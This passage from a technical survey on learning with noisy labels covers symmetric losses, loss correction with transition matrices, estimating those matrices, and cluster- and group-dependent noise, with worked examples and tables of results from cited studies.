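(1 − 2ρ) φ(z) + ρ [φ(z) + φ(−z)].

For the 0-1 loss the bracket is always 1, because either the prediction or its opposite is wrong. The noise therefore only adds a constant and does not change the ranking of classifiers. For the logistic loss the bracket grows with confidence, from 1.39 at z = 0 to 5.01 at z = 5, whether the prediction is right or wrong, so noise penalizes confident scores. If the classifier cannot set its score at each input separately, the penalty at one input can cause mistakes at another.

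Long and Servedio (2010), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, built a data set of four examples on which this happens. Boosting algorithms combine many weak rules by a weighted vote, and many of them work by minimising a convex loss. Each example has two features, and the correct label is always +1. They place a "large margin" example at (1, 0), a "puller" at (γ, 5γ) and two "penalizers" at (γ, −γ), where γ is a small positive number. The rule that answers +1 whenever the first feature is positive gets all four right.

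With γ = 0.05 and 20% noise, minimizing the logistic loss misclassifies half of the examples, which is no better than guessing. The score is w1 x1 + w2 x2. For an example whose correct label appears 80% of the time, the loss is lowest at a score of ln 4, about 1.39. The large-margin example's score is w1, so it keeps w1 near that value. If w2 is zero, the other three examples score less than 0.1, and raising their scores would reduce the loss. Adding 1 to w2 raises the puller's score by 0.25 and lowers each penalizer's score by only 0.05, so the loss falls as w2 grows from zero. The minimum is at about w1 = 1.64 and w2 = 2.60, where the large-margin example scores 1.64, the puller 0.73 and both penalizers −0.05, so the penalizers are misclassified as −1. With clean labels, the loss does not limit w1 in this way, and training classifies all four examples correctly.

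Long and Servedio prove that for every smooth convex loss of this kind, and every noise rate above zero and below one half, some γ produces the same failure. Stopping after a fixed number of training rounds does not prevent it, and neither does fixing a limit on the total size of the weights in advance. They also tested three boosting algorithms on a larger artificial problem with 10% of the labels flipped. The average training error was 33% for AdaBoost, 30% for LogitBoost and 27% for MadaBoost.

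Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023), in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, attribute the result to the class of linear classifiers, though many researchers had taken it as a case against convex losses. Long and Servedio's own explanation partly supports this view. They write that their construction forces a linear rule to choose between many errors with small losses and a few with large losses, a choice that an unrestricted classifier avoids. In the example, a classifier free to choose its score at each point would give all four examples a score of 1.39 and make no mistakes.

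*Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) proves the general version. If the class contains all functions, any loss whose minimiser on clean data is the Bayes classifier also leads to the Bayes classifier under independent noise, because the observed probability of +1, (1 − 2ρ)η(x) + ρ, is above one half exactly where η(x) is. The failure therefore requires both a restricted class and a loss that penalises confidence. A rich class avoids it but needs more examples.

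### Symmetric losses

The other remedy is to choose a loss for which the bracket φ(z) + φ(−z) is constant. Such a loss is called symmetric. With a symmetric loss, independent noise does not change which of two classifiers has the lower expected loss, whether the class of classifiers is rich or restricted.

If φ is convex and φ(z) = C − φ(−z), then φ is also concave, so its graph is a straight line. Van Rooyen and colleagues call the resulting loss, 1 − z, the "unhinged" loss, after the hinge loss used in support vector machines, which is the same line cut off at zero. Up to scaling and shifting, it is the only convex loss with this robustness. On Long and Servedio's data, its minimiser points along the sum of the four examples, which is (1.15, 0.15) for γ = 0.05, and classifies all four correctly. Noise of 20% multiplies this sum by 0.6 on average, which shortens it without changing its direction.

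The unhinged loss falls without limit as correct scores grow, so the weights need a cap. Van Rooyen and colleagues show that ordinary convex losses lead to nearly the same solution under a strong penalty on large weights, because small weights keep all scores near zero, where any smooth loss is nearly linear. This is compatible with Long and Servedio's result, because they fix the limit on the weights first and then choose data on which learning fails under that limit, whereas a practitioner can tighten the limit for the data at hand. But robustness guarantees only that noise does not make the solution worse. Van Rooyen and colleagues note that a loss that is always zero is also robust, but useless. A linear rule that points along an average of the examples can be poor even with clean labels.

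Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, extended the idea to k classes. Their condition is that the losses for all k possible labels add up to the same constant C, whatever the prediction. Under uniform flips, the loss on the k − 1 wrong labels is then C minus the loss on the correct one, and the noisy risk for the loss L becomes

R̃_L = Cρ/(k − 1) + [1 − kρ/(k − 1)] R_L.

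The slope is positive when ρ is below (k − 1)/k, the same threshold as before. A neural network usually turns its scores into a probability for each class. The mean absolute error is 2 − 2u, where u is the probability that the network gives to the observed label. This loss meets the condition because the k probabilities add up to 1. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is −ln u, which does not meet the condition and has no upper limit.

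Ghosh and colleagues trained networks with each loss on data with uniform label flips and tested them on clean labels. The table gives the test accuracies on handwritten digits (MNIST, ten classes), small photographs (CIFAR-10, ten classes) and news stories (RCV1, 50 classes).

| Data and loss | No noise | 30% noise | 60% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, cross-entropy | 99.4% | 91.4% | 58.9% |
| MNIST, mean absolute error | 99.2% | 98.9% | 98.0% |
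| CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | 78.1% | 56.0% | 30.8% |
| CIFAR-10, mean absolute error | 78.1% | 70.1% | 53.3% |
| RCV1, cross-entropy | 91.3% | 87.4% | 79.1% |
| RCV1, mean absolute error | 87.3% | 86.9% | 86.4% |

All of these noise rates are far below the thresholds of 90% and 98%, yet cross-entropy loses most of its accuracy on the photographs. Independent noise is therefore harmless only in the sense that the correct answer can still be recovered in principle. The symmetric loss does much better, but its accuracy still drops from 78% to 53% on CIFAR-10. One likely reason is that learning from noisy labels takes more examples. With ten classes and 60% noise the slope is 1/3, so by the sample-size argument training needs 9 times as many examples, and the 50,000 training images are equivalent to roughly 5,600 clean ones.

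Another drawback of the mean absolute error is that it is four points behind on the clean news stories. Ghosh and colleagues report that training with it is slow. If the network gives an example's observed label probability u, the example pushes that label's score by 2u(1 − u) under the mean absolute error and by 1 − u under cross-entropy. When u is 0.01, these are 0.02 and 0.99. Such an example may be mislabelled, in which case ignoring it is right, but it may also be correctly labelled and difficult, and then the network hardly learns from it.

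Later work tries to keep the robustness and recover the speed. *Variation-Bounded Loss for Noise-Tolerant Learning* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) defines the variation ratio of a loss as its greatest steepness, as a function of u, divided by its least. The ratio is 1 for the mean absolute error and infinite for cross-entropy. The paper proves that a loss tolerates the noise if its variation ratio is no larger than the frequency of the correct label divided by that of the most common wrong one. With ten classes and 80% uniform noise, this limit is 0.2/(0.8/9) = 2.25. Replacing −ln u by −ln(u + a) gives a ratio of (1 + a)/a, so a = 0.8 is enough. This condition is looser than symmetry, but the proof treats each input separately, so unlike the symmetric result it relies on a rich class. Choosing the loss also requires a rough idea of the noise rate, since a ratio far below the limit brings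 back the slow training.

Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*, split any loss into its average over all k labels, which is the same whichever label the example has, and a symmetric remainder. Uniform noise multiplies the symmetric part by 1 − kρ/(k − 1) and leaves the average unchanged, so the average dominates training more as noise increases. Subtracting the average prevents this. For cross-entropy, the result is a multi-class version of the unhinged loss, which they then blend with the mean absolute error. The unhinged loss gains robustness by continuing to push on examples that the network already gets right, which are probably clean, while the mean absolute error gains it by pushing less on those the network gets wrong.

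### Fitting the wrong labels

Ranking classifiers by noisy risk helps only if training error is a fair guide to noisy risk, which may not be true for large networks. Zhang and colleagues (2017), whose experiments Lemire Paquin and colleagues summarise, trained several deep networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images with random labels. The networks fitted the labels easily, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that such networks have enough capacity to memorise an entire data set. With ten classes, a random label is wrong 90% of the time, which is exactly the tipping point, so there was nothing to learn from these labels. Zero training error is therefore no evidence that a network has learned anything, and bounds like Vapnik's don't help with a class that can fit any labels.

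The nearest-neighbour rule shows how memorising noisy labels can cause errors. If every input has one correct label and close neighbours share it, the rule copies a wrong label with probability equal to the flip rate ρ. At 20% noise its clean risk is about 20% for any sample size, although a majority vote among many neighbours would nearly always be right.

*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) proves that a small convolutional network trained by gradient descent on the logistic loss learns in two stages, rather than memorising everything at once. Each artificial input has two patches. One is a fixed pattern multiplied by the correct label, +1 or −1, and the other is random and different for every example. Some labels are then flipped.

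In the first stage the network learns the shared pattern. Each correctly labelled example pushes the weights towards it and each mislabelled one pushes them away, so at 20% noise the net push is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 of what it would be with clean labels. The random patches have no common direction, so only a patch's own example pushes the weights towards it. At the end of this stage the network classifies every training example by its correct label, including the mislabelled ones. In the second stage the correctly labelled examples have a small loss and push less and less. The mislabelled ones still have a large loss, which the network reduces by memorising their random patches. By the time the training loss is close to zero, the network has fitted a fixed share of the wrong labels, and its test error is at least half the lower of the two classes' flip rates, or 10% when both rates are 20%.

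That lower bound depends on an unusual test set, where every input reuses a random patch from the training data with fresh noise added. The paper presents this as a model of misleading features that recur in real data, but a network tested on entirely new patches may not do as badly. The theorem also assumes that inputs have far more dimensions than there are training examples, and that the strength of the pattern and the sample size are in a particular balance.

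Within these limits, the theorem explains why two common remedies work. One is to stop training at the end of the first stage, when the network has a low test error. The other is to continue training from that point on only the examples with a small loss, which are the correctly labelled ones because the network's predictions still differ from all the wrong labels.

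## Class-conditional noise, with a flip rate for each class

With two classes, a model of class-conditional noise needs only two numbers, one for each true class: ρ₊, the probability that a positive example has the label −1, and ρ₋, the probability that a negative example has the label +1. With more classes, it needs the transition matrix T, whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that an example of true class i has the label j. Each row of T adds up to 1. (Some papers swap the rows and columns.)

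Sometimes the noise affects only one class. For example, a researcher may have a set of confirmed cases of a disease and many unexamined records, and label all the unexamined records negative. Every +1 label is then correct, so ρ₋ is 0, and ρ₊ is the share of true cases that nobody has confirmed. This problem is known as learning from positive and unlabelled examples, and Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues treat it as a case of class-conditional noise in *Learning with Noisy Labels*. The model fits only if a mild case is as likely to be confirmed as a severe one.

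Confusion between similar classes is another source. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, give as examples dog breeds, bird species and narrow categories of clothing, which non-experts may be unable to tell apart in any picture. T then has a few large off-diagonal entries and many near zero.

Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, explain why theorists require ρ₊ + ρ₋ to be less than 1. If the sum is 1, positives and negatives are equally likely to be labelled +1 (1 − ρ₊ = ρ₋), so the labels carry no information. If it is above 1, swapping all the labels would bring it below 1, but a learner who sees only the noisy data cannot tell that the swap is needed.

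### The price of each kind of error

A mistake on an example with flip rate ρ counts 1 − 2ρ times in the noisy risk. Let FN(h) and FP(h) be the shares of the population that are false negatives and false positives of h. Then

R̃(h) = E[ρ] + (1 − 2ρ₊) FN(h) + (1 − 2ρ₋) FP(h).

Suppose that ρ₋ = 0.4 and ρ₊ = 0 in the running example. Half of the inputs are negative, so 20% of all labels are wrong. False negatives count fully and false positives only one fifth:

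R̃(h1) = 0.20 + 0.09 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.294,

R̃(h2) = 0.20 + 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.11 = 0.242.

With a large sample, ERM therefore picks h2, the worse classifier, because most of its mistakes are false positives, which this noise discounts. Independent noise with the same 20% of wrong labels left h1 ahead. When only the negatives are flipped, the order reverses once ρ₋ exceeds about 0.11, when fewer than 6% of all labels are wrong. Flipping only the positives (ρ₊ = 0.4 and ρ₋ = 0) would instead favor h1, with a noisy risk of 0.238 against 0.314 for h2.

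The noise also raises the share of examples labelled +1 from 50% to 70%, although the true classes are as common as before. This increase can be mistaken for label shift, which is a change in how common the true classes are.

### The moved threshold

The noise can mislead a rich class too. Let η̃(x) be the probability that the observed label at x is +1. A positive keeps its label with probability 1 − ρ₊ and a negative becomes +1 with probability ρ₋, so

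η̃(x) = (1 − ρ₊)η(x) + ρ₋(1 − η(x)) = (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)η(x) + ρ₋.

The best classifier for noisy labels predicts +1 where η̃(x) is above one half. Solving for η(x), as Natarajan and colleagues do, gives

η(x) > (1/2 − ρ₋) / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋).

When the two flip rates are equal, the right-hand side is 1/2, the same as without noise. With ρ₋ = 0.4 and ρ₊ = 0, it is 0.1/0.6 = 1/6. An input that is positive 30% of the time then has the noisy label +1 58% of the time, so a classifier that minimizes error on the noisy labels predicts +1 for it and is wrong 70% of the time instead of 30%. If a tenth of all inputs are like this one, they alone add 0.04 to the risk.

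The formula for η̃ is an increasing straight line in η, so the noise never changes which of two inputs is more likely to be positive. A model that estimates η̃ well therefore ranks inputs correctly and needs only a different cut-off. The clean threshold η = 1/2 corresponds to η̃ = (1 − ρ₊ + ρ₋)/2, or 0.7 in the example. If 70% of the true cases in the disease example are unconfirmed, even a certain case has the label +1 only 30% of the time. The usual cut-off of 0.5 then classifies everyone as healthy, and the right cut-off is 0.15.

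### When the bias matters

With a rich class of classifiers, the noise does lasting harm only at inputs where η(x) lies between the moved threshold and 1/2. If every label is certain, η(x) is always 0 or 1. The moved threshold lies between those values as long as both flip rates are below one half, so the best classifier for noisy labels is also the best for clean ones. If one rate is above one half, the threshold falls outside the range from 0 to 1, and the classifier gives the same answer everywhere. With more than two classes, the equivalent condition is that the correct label remains the most common one at every input. As with independent noise, this holds up to a flip rate of 50% if all of a class's errors go to one other class, and up to a higher rate if they spread evenly over several.

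In *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction*, Feng, Zhi and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for many classes: correcting the noise can help only on inputs where the noise changes the most probable label. They argue that these inputs are mostly ambiguous, which could explain why correction helped more in their experiments on CIFAR-100, which has 100 fine-grained classes, than on CIFAR-10.

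When the hypothesis class is restricted, class-conditional noise can harm ERM even if the input determines the clean label. The running example has such labels, and both flip rates are below one half, but ERM still picks h2 because neither classifier is right everywhere and the noise changes how much each mistake counts.

### Correcting the loss

If the rates are known, a corrected loss can undo the bias. Natarajan and colleagues look for a loss ℓ̃ whose average over the flips equals the clean loss ℓ. For a given prediction, this gives one equation for each true class:

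(1 − ρ₊) ℓ̃(+1) + ρ₊ ℓ̃(−1) = ℓ(+1),

ρ₋ ℓ̃(+1) + (1 − ρ₋) ℓ̃(−1) = ℓ(−1),

where the number in brackets is the label that the prediction is scored against. With ρ₊ = 0 and ρ₋ = 0.4, the first equation gives ℓ̃(+1) = ℓ(+1), and the second then gives ℓ̃(−1) = [ℓ(−1) − 0.4 ℓ(+1)]/0.6. For the 0-1 loss, the corrected values are as follows.

| | Observed label +1 | Observed label −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction +1 | 0 | 1.67 |
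| Prediction −1 | 1 | −0.67 |

For an example whose true label is −1 and that h classifies correctly, the observed label is +1 with probability 0.4 and −1 with probability 0.6, so the corrected loss averages 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 0.67 = 0, which is the clean loss. Over the whole running example, the corrected loss averages 0.11 for h1 and 0.13 for h2, which are their clean risks.

Changing a prediction from +1 to −1 raises the corrected loss by 1 if the observed label is +1 and lowers it by 2.33 if it is −1. For the 0-1 loss, the correction therefore amounts to giving disagreement with an observed +1 a weight of 0.3 and disagreement with an observed −1 a weight of 0.7. The second weight is larger because an observed −1 is always right in this example, while many of the +1s are wrong. Natarajan and colleagues prove that such weights work for any pair of flip rates that add up to less than 1. Their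 result explains why earlier practitioners had some success with weighted losses on positive and unlabelled data. *Cost-Sensitive Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2018) extends the approach to other common measures of performance.

Patrini and colleagues generalise the method to k classes. Their backward correction multiplies the list of losses for the k possible labels by the inverse of T. In the example, T and its inverse are

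T = [1, 0; 0.4, 0.6], T⁻¹ = [1, 0; −0.67, 1.67],

where the semicolon separates the rows for +1 and −1. The second row of T⁻¹ contains the weights in the formula for ℓ̃(−1).

Their forward correction changes the prediction instead of the loss. The network estimates the probability of each true class. Training multiplies these estimates by T to get the probability of each observed label, and the loss compares the result with the label in the data. If the network gives an input a 30% chance of being positive, the predicted chance of an observed +1 is 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.58. For the input described earlier, this matches the data exactly, so the loss is lowest when the network outputs the clean probability of 0.3. After training, users read the network's output without applying T. *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026) describes a method that trains this way and then blends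 the network's predictions with the observed labels to repair the labels.

Averaged over the label noise, the backward-corrected loss equals the clean loss for every classifier, so its guarantee also holds for restricted classes of classifiers. For example, the ordinary logistic loss fails on Long and Servedio's four examples, but the backward-corrected logistic loss averages to the clean loss, and training on the clean loss classifies all four correctly. Natarajan and colleagues show that the corrected logistic loss is still convex, although the corrected hinge loss is not. The guarantee for forward correction covers only the best of all possible classifiers, so it requires a class rich enough to contain that classifier.

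### The cost in variance

Backward correction multiplies some losses by large numbers, which makes its results vary more from sample to sample. With 10,000 noisy examples, ERM using the corrected 0-1 loss picks h2 about 0.5% of the time, compared with 0.002% for clean data, and it needs about 2.4 times as many examples to be equally reliable. This multiple grows without limit as the sum of the flip rates approaches 1. In Natarajan and colleagues' bound, the part of the error that depends on sample size grows by the factor (1 + |ρ₊ − ρ₋|)/(1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋), which is 2.3 in the example and 11 for rates of 0.5 and 0.4.

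Natarajan and colleagues report mixed results on real data. With ρ₊ = 0.3 and ρ₋ = 0.1, the corrected logistic loss reached 84.4% accuracy on a heart disease data set, but a support vector machine with weighted costs reached only 57.0%, barely above the 55.6% from always predicting the more common class. On the breast cancer data, no method beat that baseline. They chose the rates and weights by accuracy on held-out noisy labels, which is a questionable guide when the rates differ. In the running example, held-out noisy labels would favour h2, just as the training labels do.

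A further problem for neural networks is that cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a corrected loss that subtracts a multiple of it has no lower limit. In the example, the corrected loss for an observed −1 is 1.67 ℓ(−1) − 0.67 ℓ(+1). If the network gives the class +1 a probability of one in a million, this loss is about −9.2, and it keeps falling as the probability shrinks. On average, higher losses on examples labelled +1 would offset this, but a network that can fit each example separately can avoid those higher losses.

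Patrini and colleagues compared the two corrections on images after flipping some labels to similar classes, such as truck to car, cat to dog and the digit 2 to 7. The table gives test accuracy on clean labels for residual networks with 32 layers on CIFAR-10 and 44 on CIFAR-100.

| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean labels, no correction | 97.9% | 90.1% | 68.5% |
| 20% flips, no correction | 97.5% | 89.0% | 63.5% |
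| 60% flips, no correction | 53.0% | 53.6% | 17.1% |
| 60% flips, backward, exact T | 93.0% | 74.3% | 36.8% |
| 60% flips, forward, exact T | 97.3% | 87.6% | 68.4% |
| 60% flips, backward, estimated T | 67.4% | 66.7% | 18.5% |
| 60% flips, forward, estimated T | 64.9% | 77.6% | 15.9% |

The uncorrected results fit the theory. The labels of these images are nearly certain, so flips of 20% do little harm on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Flips of 60% make a wrong label the most common one in every affected class. Forward correction with the exact matrix recovers almost all of the lost accuracy. Backward correction does worse, although both methods would give the right answer with infinite data. Patrini and colleagues suspect that the cause is the matrix inversion or the changed shape of the loss, and Feng and colleagues point to the negative weights.

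### Memorising with the exact matrix

Even with the exact matrix, forward correction can fail if training goes on too long. Feng and colleagues found that test accuracy peaked and then fell until the correction had no advantage over ordinary training. They explain this by considering a network that fits each example on its own, which minimises the forward loss by predicting the true class most likely to produce the observed label. In the two-class example, a positive produces the label +1 with probability 1 and a negative with probability 0.4, so the network predicts +1 for an observed +1. It predicts −1 for an observed −1, because only negatives produce that label. The network therefore memorises every label, right or wrong, as it would without correction.

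In *Selective Posterior Margin Regularization for Forward-Corrected Classification*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found a smaller decline. With the exact T and 80% uniform noise on CIFAR-10, forward correction reached 68.4% accuracy after 200 passes through the data and 72.0% with early stopping. With 40% flips between similar classes, the figures were 87.5% and 88.0%.

Their remedy uses information that forward correction already computes. Suppose the network gives an input a 10% chance of being positive and the observed label is +1. The probability that the input is positive and gets this label is 0.1 × 1 = 0.10, and the probability that it is negative and gets this label is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, so the label is wrong with probability 0.36/0.46, or 78%. The method pushes the network towards the most probable class, and pushes harder when the gap in probability between that class and the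 next is larger. It beat forward correction trained for the full length by 2.5 to 7.0 points on five benchmarks, and forward correction with early stopping and a standard form of data augmentation by 0.7 to 2.5 points.

### Anchor points and the estimation of T

In most applications T is unknown. Patrini and colleagues estimate it from anchor points (which they call "perfect examples"), inputs that certainly belong to one class. At an anchor point for class i, the probabilities of the observed labels are row i of T. They train an ordinary network on the noisy labels, find the input to which it gives the highest probability of label i, and use the network's probabilities for that input as the estimate of row i. With two classes, the lowest value of η̃ estimates ρ₋, and 1 minus the highest value estimates ρ₊.

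If no input's true label is certain, the noisy data may not determine T. Suppose η̃ ranges from 0.46 to 1. Then ρ₋ could be 0.46, with some inputs certainly negative, or 0.4, with even the inputs most likely to be negative being positive 10% of the time. The noisy data look the same in both cases. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) shows that consistent estimation is possible if most labels are correct on average and the two classes are "mutually irreducible", meaning that neither class's distribution of inputs is a mixture of the other's with something else. Mutual irreducibility rules out the second explanation, in which a fixed share of the positive class's inputs is distributed exactly like the negatives.

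The anchor method also needs class i to produce the label i more often than any other class does. With two classes, this is the condition ρ₊ + ρ₋ < 1. The requirement fails for some classes when Patrini and colleagues flip labels at a rate of 60%. In that case 40% of 7s keep their label but 60% of 2s are labeled 7, so the input most likely to be labeled 7 is a 2, and the method copies the wrong row. The same happens to cats and dogs in CIFAR-10 and to every class in CIFAR-100, where the accuracy of forward correction with the estimated matrix fell to 15.9%.

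Another weakness is that the method depends on an estimated probability at a single input. De Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* that such estimates can improve very slowly as data accumulate. In the worst case, for a class probability that varies only moderately smoothly over 16 features, the error shrinks like n^(−1/18), where n is the number of examples, so halving it takes about 260,000 times as many examples.

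Their alternative, published in September 2026, replaces the single input with a group of inputs. For each class j, it uses half of the noisy data to train a classifier that separates examples labelled j from all others. It then ranks the other half by the classifier's score and accepts the examples above a cut-off. The cut-off is chosen to give the highest share of label j while accepting at least a minimum number of examples. The accepted examples should nearly all belong to class j, so the frequencies of their observed labels estimate row j of T. If 600 of 1,000 accepted examples have the label "cat" and 300 have the label "dog", the estimates are 0.6 and 0.3. A second version trains the classifier with a penalty for rejecting examples and tries many values of the penalty.

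They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every entry in the row is off by at most

C (r + s) + √[2 ln(k/δ) / m].

Here k is the number of classes, m is the number of accepted examples, r is the smallest share of wrong classes that any selection of the required size could achieve, and s is the extra impurity (measured on noisy labels) from an imperfect selection. The constant C is 2 divided by the difference between the chance that class j produces the label j and the highest chance that any other class produces it. With two classes, C is 2/(1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋), or 3.3 in the running example, and the last term is about 0.09 for 1,000 accepted examples and δ = 0.05. Accepting fewer examples makes the group purer but increases the last term. The bound holds for a selection rule fixed before looking at the m examples, and choosing the cut-off on the same examples adds to the last term.

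The experiments used artificial noise. The table gives the mean absolute error over all entries of T. In the 45% setting, all the flipped labels in a class change to the same neighbouring class. The classifiers are neural networks or, for the letter and satellite data, random forests. For CIFAR-10, the experiments use a simple classifier on features from a pre-trained network.

| Data (number of classes) | 20% uniform: anchor | Ranking | Cost | 45% flips: anchor | Ranking | Cost |
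|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10) | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.029 | 0.036 | 0.015 |
| MNIST (10) | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.004 | 0.016 | 0.033 | 0.008 |
| Letter (26) | 0.044 | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.046 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| Satellite (6) | 0.022 | 0.019 | 0.021 | 0.039 | 0.044 | 0.045 |

Averaging over entries makes the errors look small. On the letter data, an average error of 0.044 over 26 entries gives a total of 1.14 per row, out of a possible 2. The anchor estimate is therefore close to useless there, while the new method cuts the total to 0.13. With 45% flips, the gap in the formula is only 0.10 and C is 20, and the anchor method is more accurate on the satellite data. De Juan and colleagues measured the error in T itself, so these results do not show how much a classifier gains from the better estimate. The new method also has to train a separate classifier for each class and may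 struggle with rare classes.

### What a wrong matrix does

An error in T matters more when the comparison is close. Only the difference between the two rates affects the weights of 0.3 and 0.7, so overestimating both rates by the same amount does not change a choice based on the 0-1 loss. This may partly explain why Natarajan and colleagues found accuracy mostly stable when they deliberately entered wrong rates. But an error in one rate can make the correction fail. If the analyst in the running example estimates ρ₋ as 0.3 instead of 0.4, h2 still has the lower corrected loss, and h1 has the lower loss only if the estimate is above about 0.325.

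Patrini and colleagues also tried the corrections on Clothing1M, which has a million clothing images in 14 classes with real labelling errors. They estimated T from 50,000 images that had both a noisy and a curated label, which avoids the problems with anchor points. Accuracy was 68.9% without correction, 69.1% with backward correction and 69.8% with forward correction. Ordinary training on only the 50,000 curated labels gave 75.2%, and fine-tuning the forward-corrected network on them gave 80.4%. Correction alone gained less than a percentage point, perhaps partly because real errors depend on the image as well as its class.

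## Cluster-dependent noise

The term "cluster-dependent noise" is used for two kinds of label noise. In the first, each cluster of examples has its own flip rate, and labels within a cluster flip independently, as when a careless team mislabels a random quarter of the pages in its archive. In the second, one mistake affects an entire cluster, as when an annotator misreads the instructions and labels every invoice with a certain layout as "letter". Both kinds can produce the same overall share of wrong labels. Independent flips mainly change how much each cluster counts in training, while a shared mistake can also reduce the effective sample size.

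### How much each cluster counts

Let π_g be the share of the population in cluster g, ρ_g its flip rate and e_g(h) the error rate of h inside it. As before, a mistake on an example with flip rate ρ counts 1 − 2ρ times in the noisy risk, so adding up the clusters gives

R̃(h) = E[ρ] + Σ_g π_g (1 − 2ρ_g) e_g(h).

Cluster g has weight π_g in the clean risk and π_g(1 − 2ρ_g) in the noisy risk. The table shows the effect in the running example, where A is 80% of the population and B is 20%.

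| Flip rate in A | Flip rate in B | Weight of A | Weight of B | R̃(h1) | R̃(h2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.110 | 0.130 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.266 | 0.278 |
| 0 | 25% | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.125 | 0.175 |
| 25% | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.290 | 0.270 |
| 10% | 60% | 0.64 | −0.04 | 0.218 | 0.294 |

Flipping 25% of the labels in A alone makes 20% of all labels wrong, as in the second row, but ERM now prefers h2. The weights of 0.4 and 0.2 are in the ratio 2:1, so ERM ranks classifiers as it would on clean data from a population with cluster shares of 2/3 and 1/3, where h1 has a risk of 0.15 and h2 a risk of 0.117. The noise in A gives B, where h1 is weak, more relative weight than its share of the actual population. If B is clean, ERM prefers h2 once the flip rate in A exceeds 12.5%. Noise in B alone widens h1's lead.

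A rich class is safe from this as long as every flip rate is below one half and each input has one correct label. All the weights are then positive, so the classifier that makes no mistakes has the lowest noisy risk. In the last row of the table, the weight of B is negative. Only 20% of all labels are wrong, so the perfect classifier has a noisy risk of 0.20, but a classifier that is right on all of A and wrong on all of B has a noisy risk of 0.16. ERM over a rich class therefore picks the second classifier.

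If the clusters and their rates are known, multiplying the loss on each example by 1/(1 − 2ρ_g) corrects the bias. With 25% noise in A, mistakes there count double. The weighted training error then averages 0.51 for h1 and 0.53 for h2, which are the clean risks plus a constant of 0.40. This correction gives noisier clusters more weight, contrary to the common instinct to give unreliable data less. Halving the weight of A would instead increase h2's false lead from 0.02 to 0.04. The instinct is sounder with a rich class, because cluster weights no longer affect which classifier is best, and putting less weight on noisy examples reduces the variance. No weight can correct for a flip rate of exactly one half, and near one half the weights become very large.

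### Constant-partition noise

Decatur (1997), in *PAC Learning with Constant-Partition Classification Noise and Applications to Decision Tree Induction*, introduced constant-partition noise, in which the flip rate is constant within each region of inputs and classes. He showed how to learn, under this noise, every class of rules learnable from statistical queries. A statistical query is a request for a population average, such as the share of emails that are spam and contain the word "free", rather than for a single example. Inside a region of inputs with flip rate ρ_g, the average of the noisy label Ỹ times any function of the input equals (1 − 2ρ_g) times the same average with the clean label, so dividing by 1 − 2ρ_g recovers the clean average.

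Decatur's result covers every class of rules that researchers then knew how to learn under independent noise. *CN = CPCN* (Ralaivola, Denis and Magnan, 2006) states the general result that the same classes are learnable under uniform classification noise (CN) and constant-partition noise (CPCN). Some classes are learnable from clean data but not from statistical queries. Diochnos gives the example of parity functions, which answer according to whether the number of 1s among some chosen features is odd or even. Learning them quickly under independent noise is an open problem that many researchers believe to be hard.

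These theorems are consistent with the reversal of h1 and h2 because they assume that the class contains a perfect classifier, and the pair {h1, h2} contains none. Practical algorithms can also fall short of the theorems' guarantees. Decatur examined ID3, CART and C4.5, which grow a decision tree by repeatedly choosing the question that best separates the labels. He found that their core is not robust to constant-partition noise or even to independent noise, and he proposed a modification based on corrected averages.

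### Groups of people

In research on fairness, the clusters are groups of people, and the flip rate usually depends on the class as well. For instance, doctors may miss a disease more often in women than in men. Wang, Liu and Levy (2020), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, give a small example of how noise in one group can harm another. Groups A and B have the same four types of input, two truly positive and two truly negative. For each type, the data contain 25 people from group A, all correctly labeled, and 100 from group B, where 70% of the true negatives are labeled +1. On each truly negative type, 70 of the 125 labels are therefore +1. A classifier that sees the input type but not the group learns to predict +1 for everyone, and is wrong about half of group A.

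Their other example concerns a common fairness rule, which requires the same true positive rate (the share of actual positives that the classifier finds) in both groups. Group A has 400 people with clean labels. Group B has 600 people, and a quarter of their labels are wrong. Ordinary training on the pooled data produces a classifier that is correct for everyone in A and about 83% of B. On the noisy labels, its true positive rates are 100% in A and 50% in B, so it breaks the rule. The best classifier that satisfies the rule on the noisy labels has a rate of 50% in both groups. On clean labels, its rates are 50% in A and 67% in B, so it still breaks the rule. Its accuracy is 50% in A, down from 100%, and still 83% in B, so enforcing the rule has helped neither group. Wang and colleagues therefore correct both the loss and the fairness constraint with flip rates for each group, using the method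 of Natarajan and colleagues.

Pooling can also protect the noisy group when the clean group is large enough. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) reports experiments on medical images that relabel 25% of one group's positive cases as negative, train ten models on these labels and ten on the original ones, and test all of them on clean data. Accuracy on the affected group mostly recovered, because the models learned the relation between image and disease from the other group. But the loss of accuracy was larger when the groups were easier to tell apart from the images. A model that can separate the groups can learn a different rule for each, including a wrong one for the mislabelled group. In one experiment the group with clean labels also lost accuracy, and the primer suggests that separate rules left less data for learning that group's rule.

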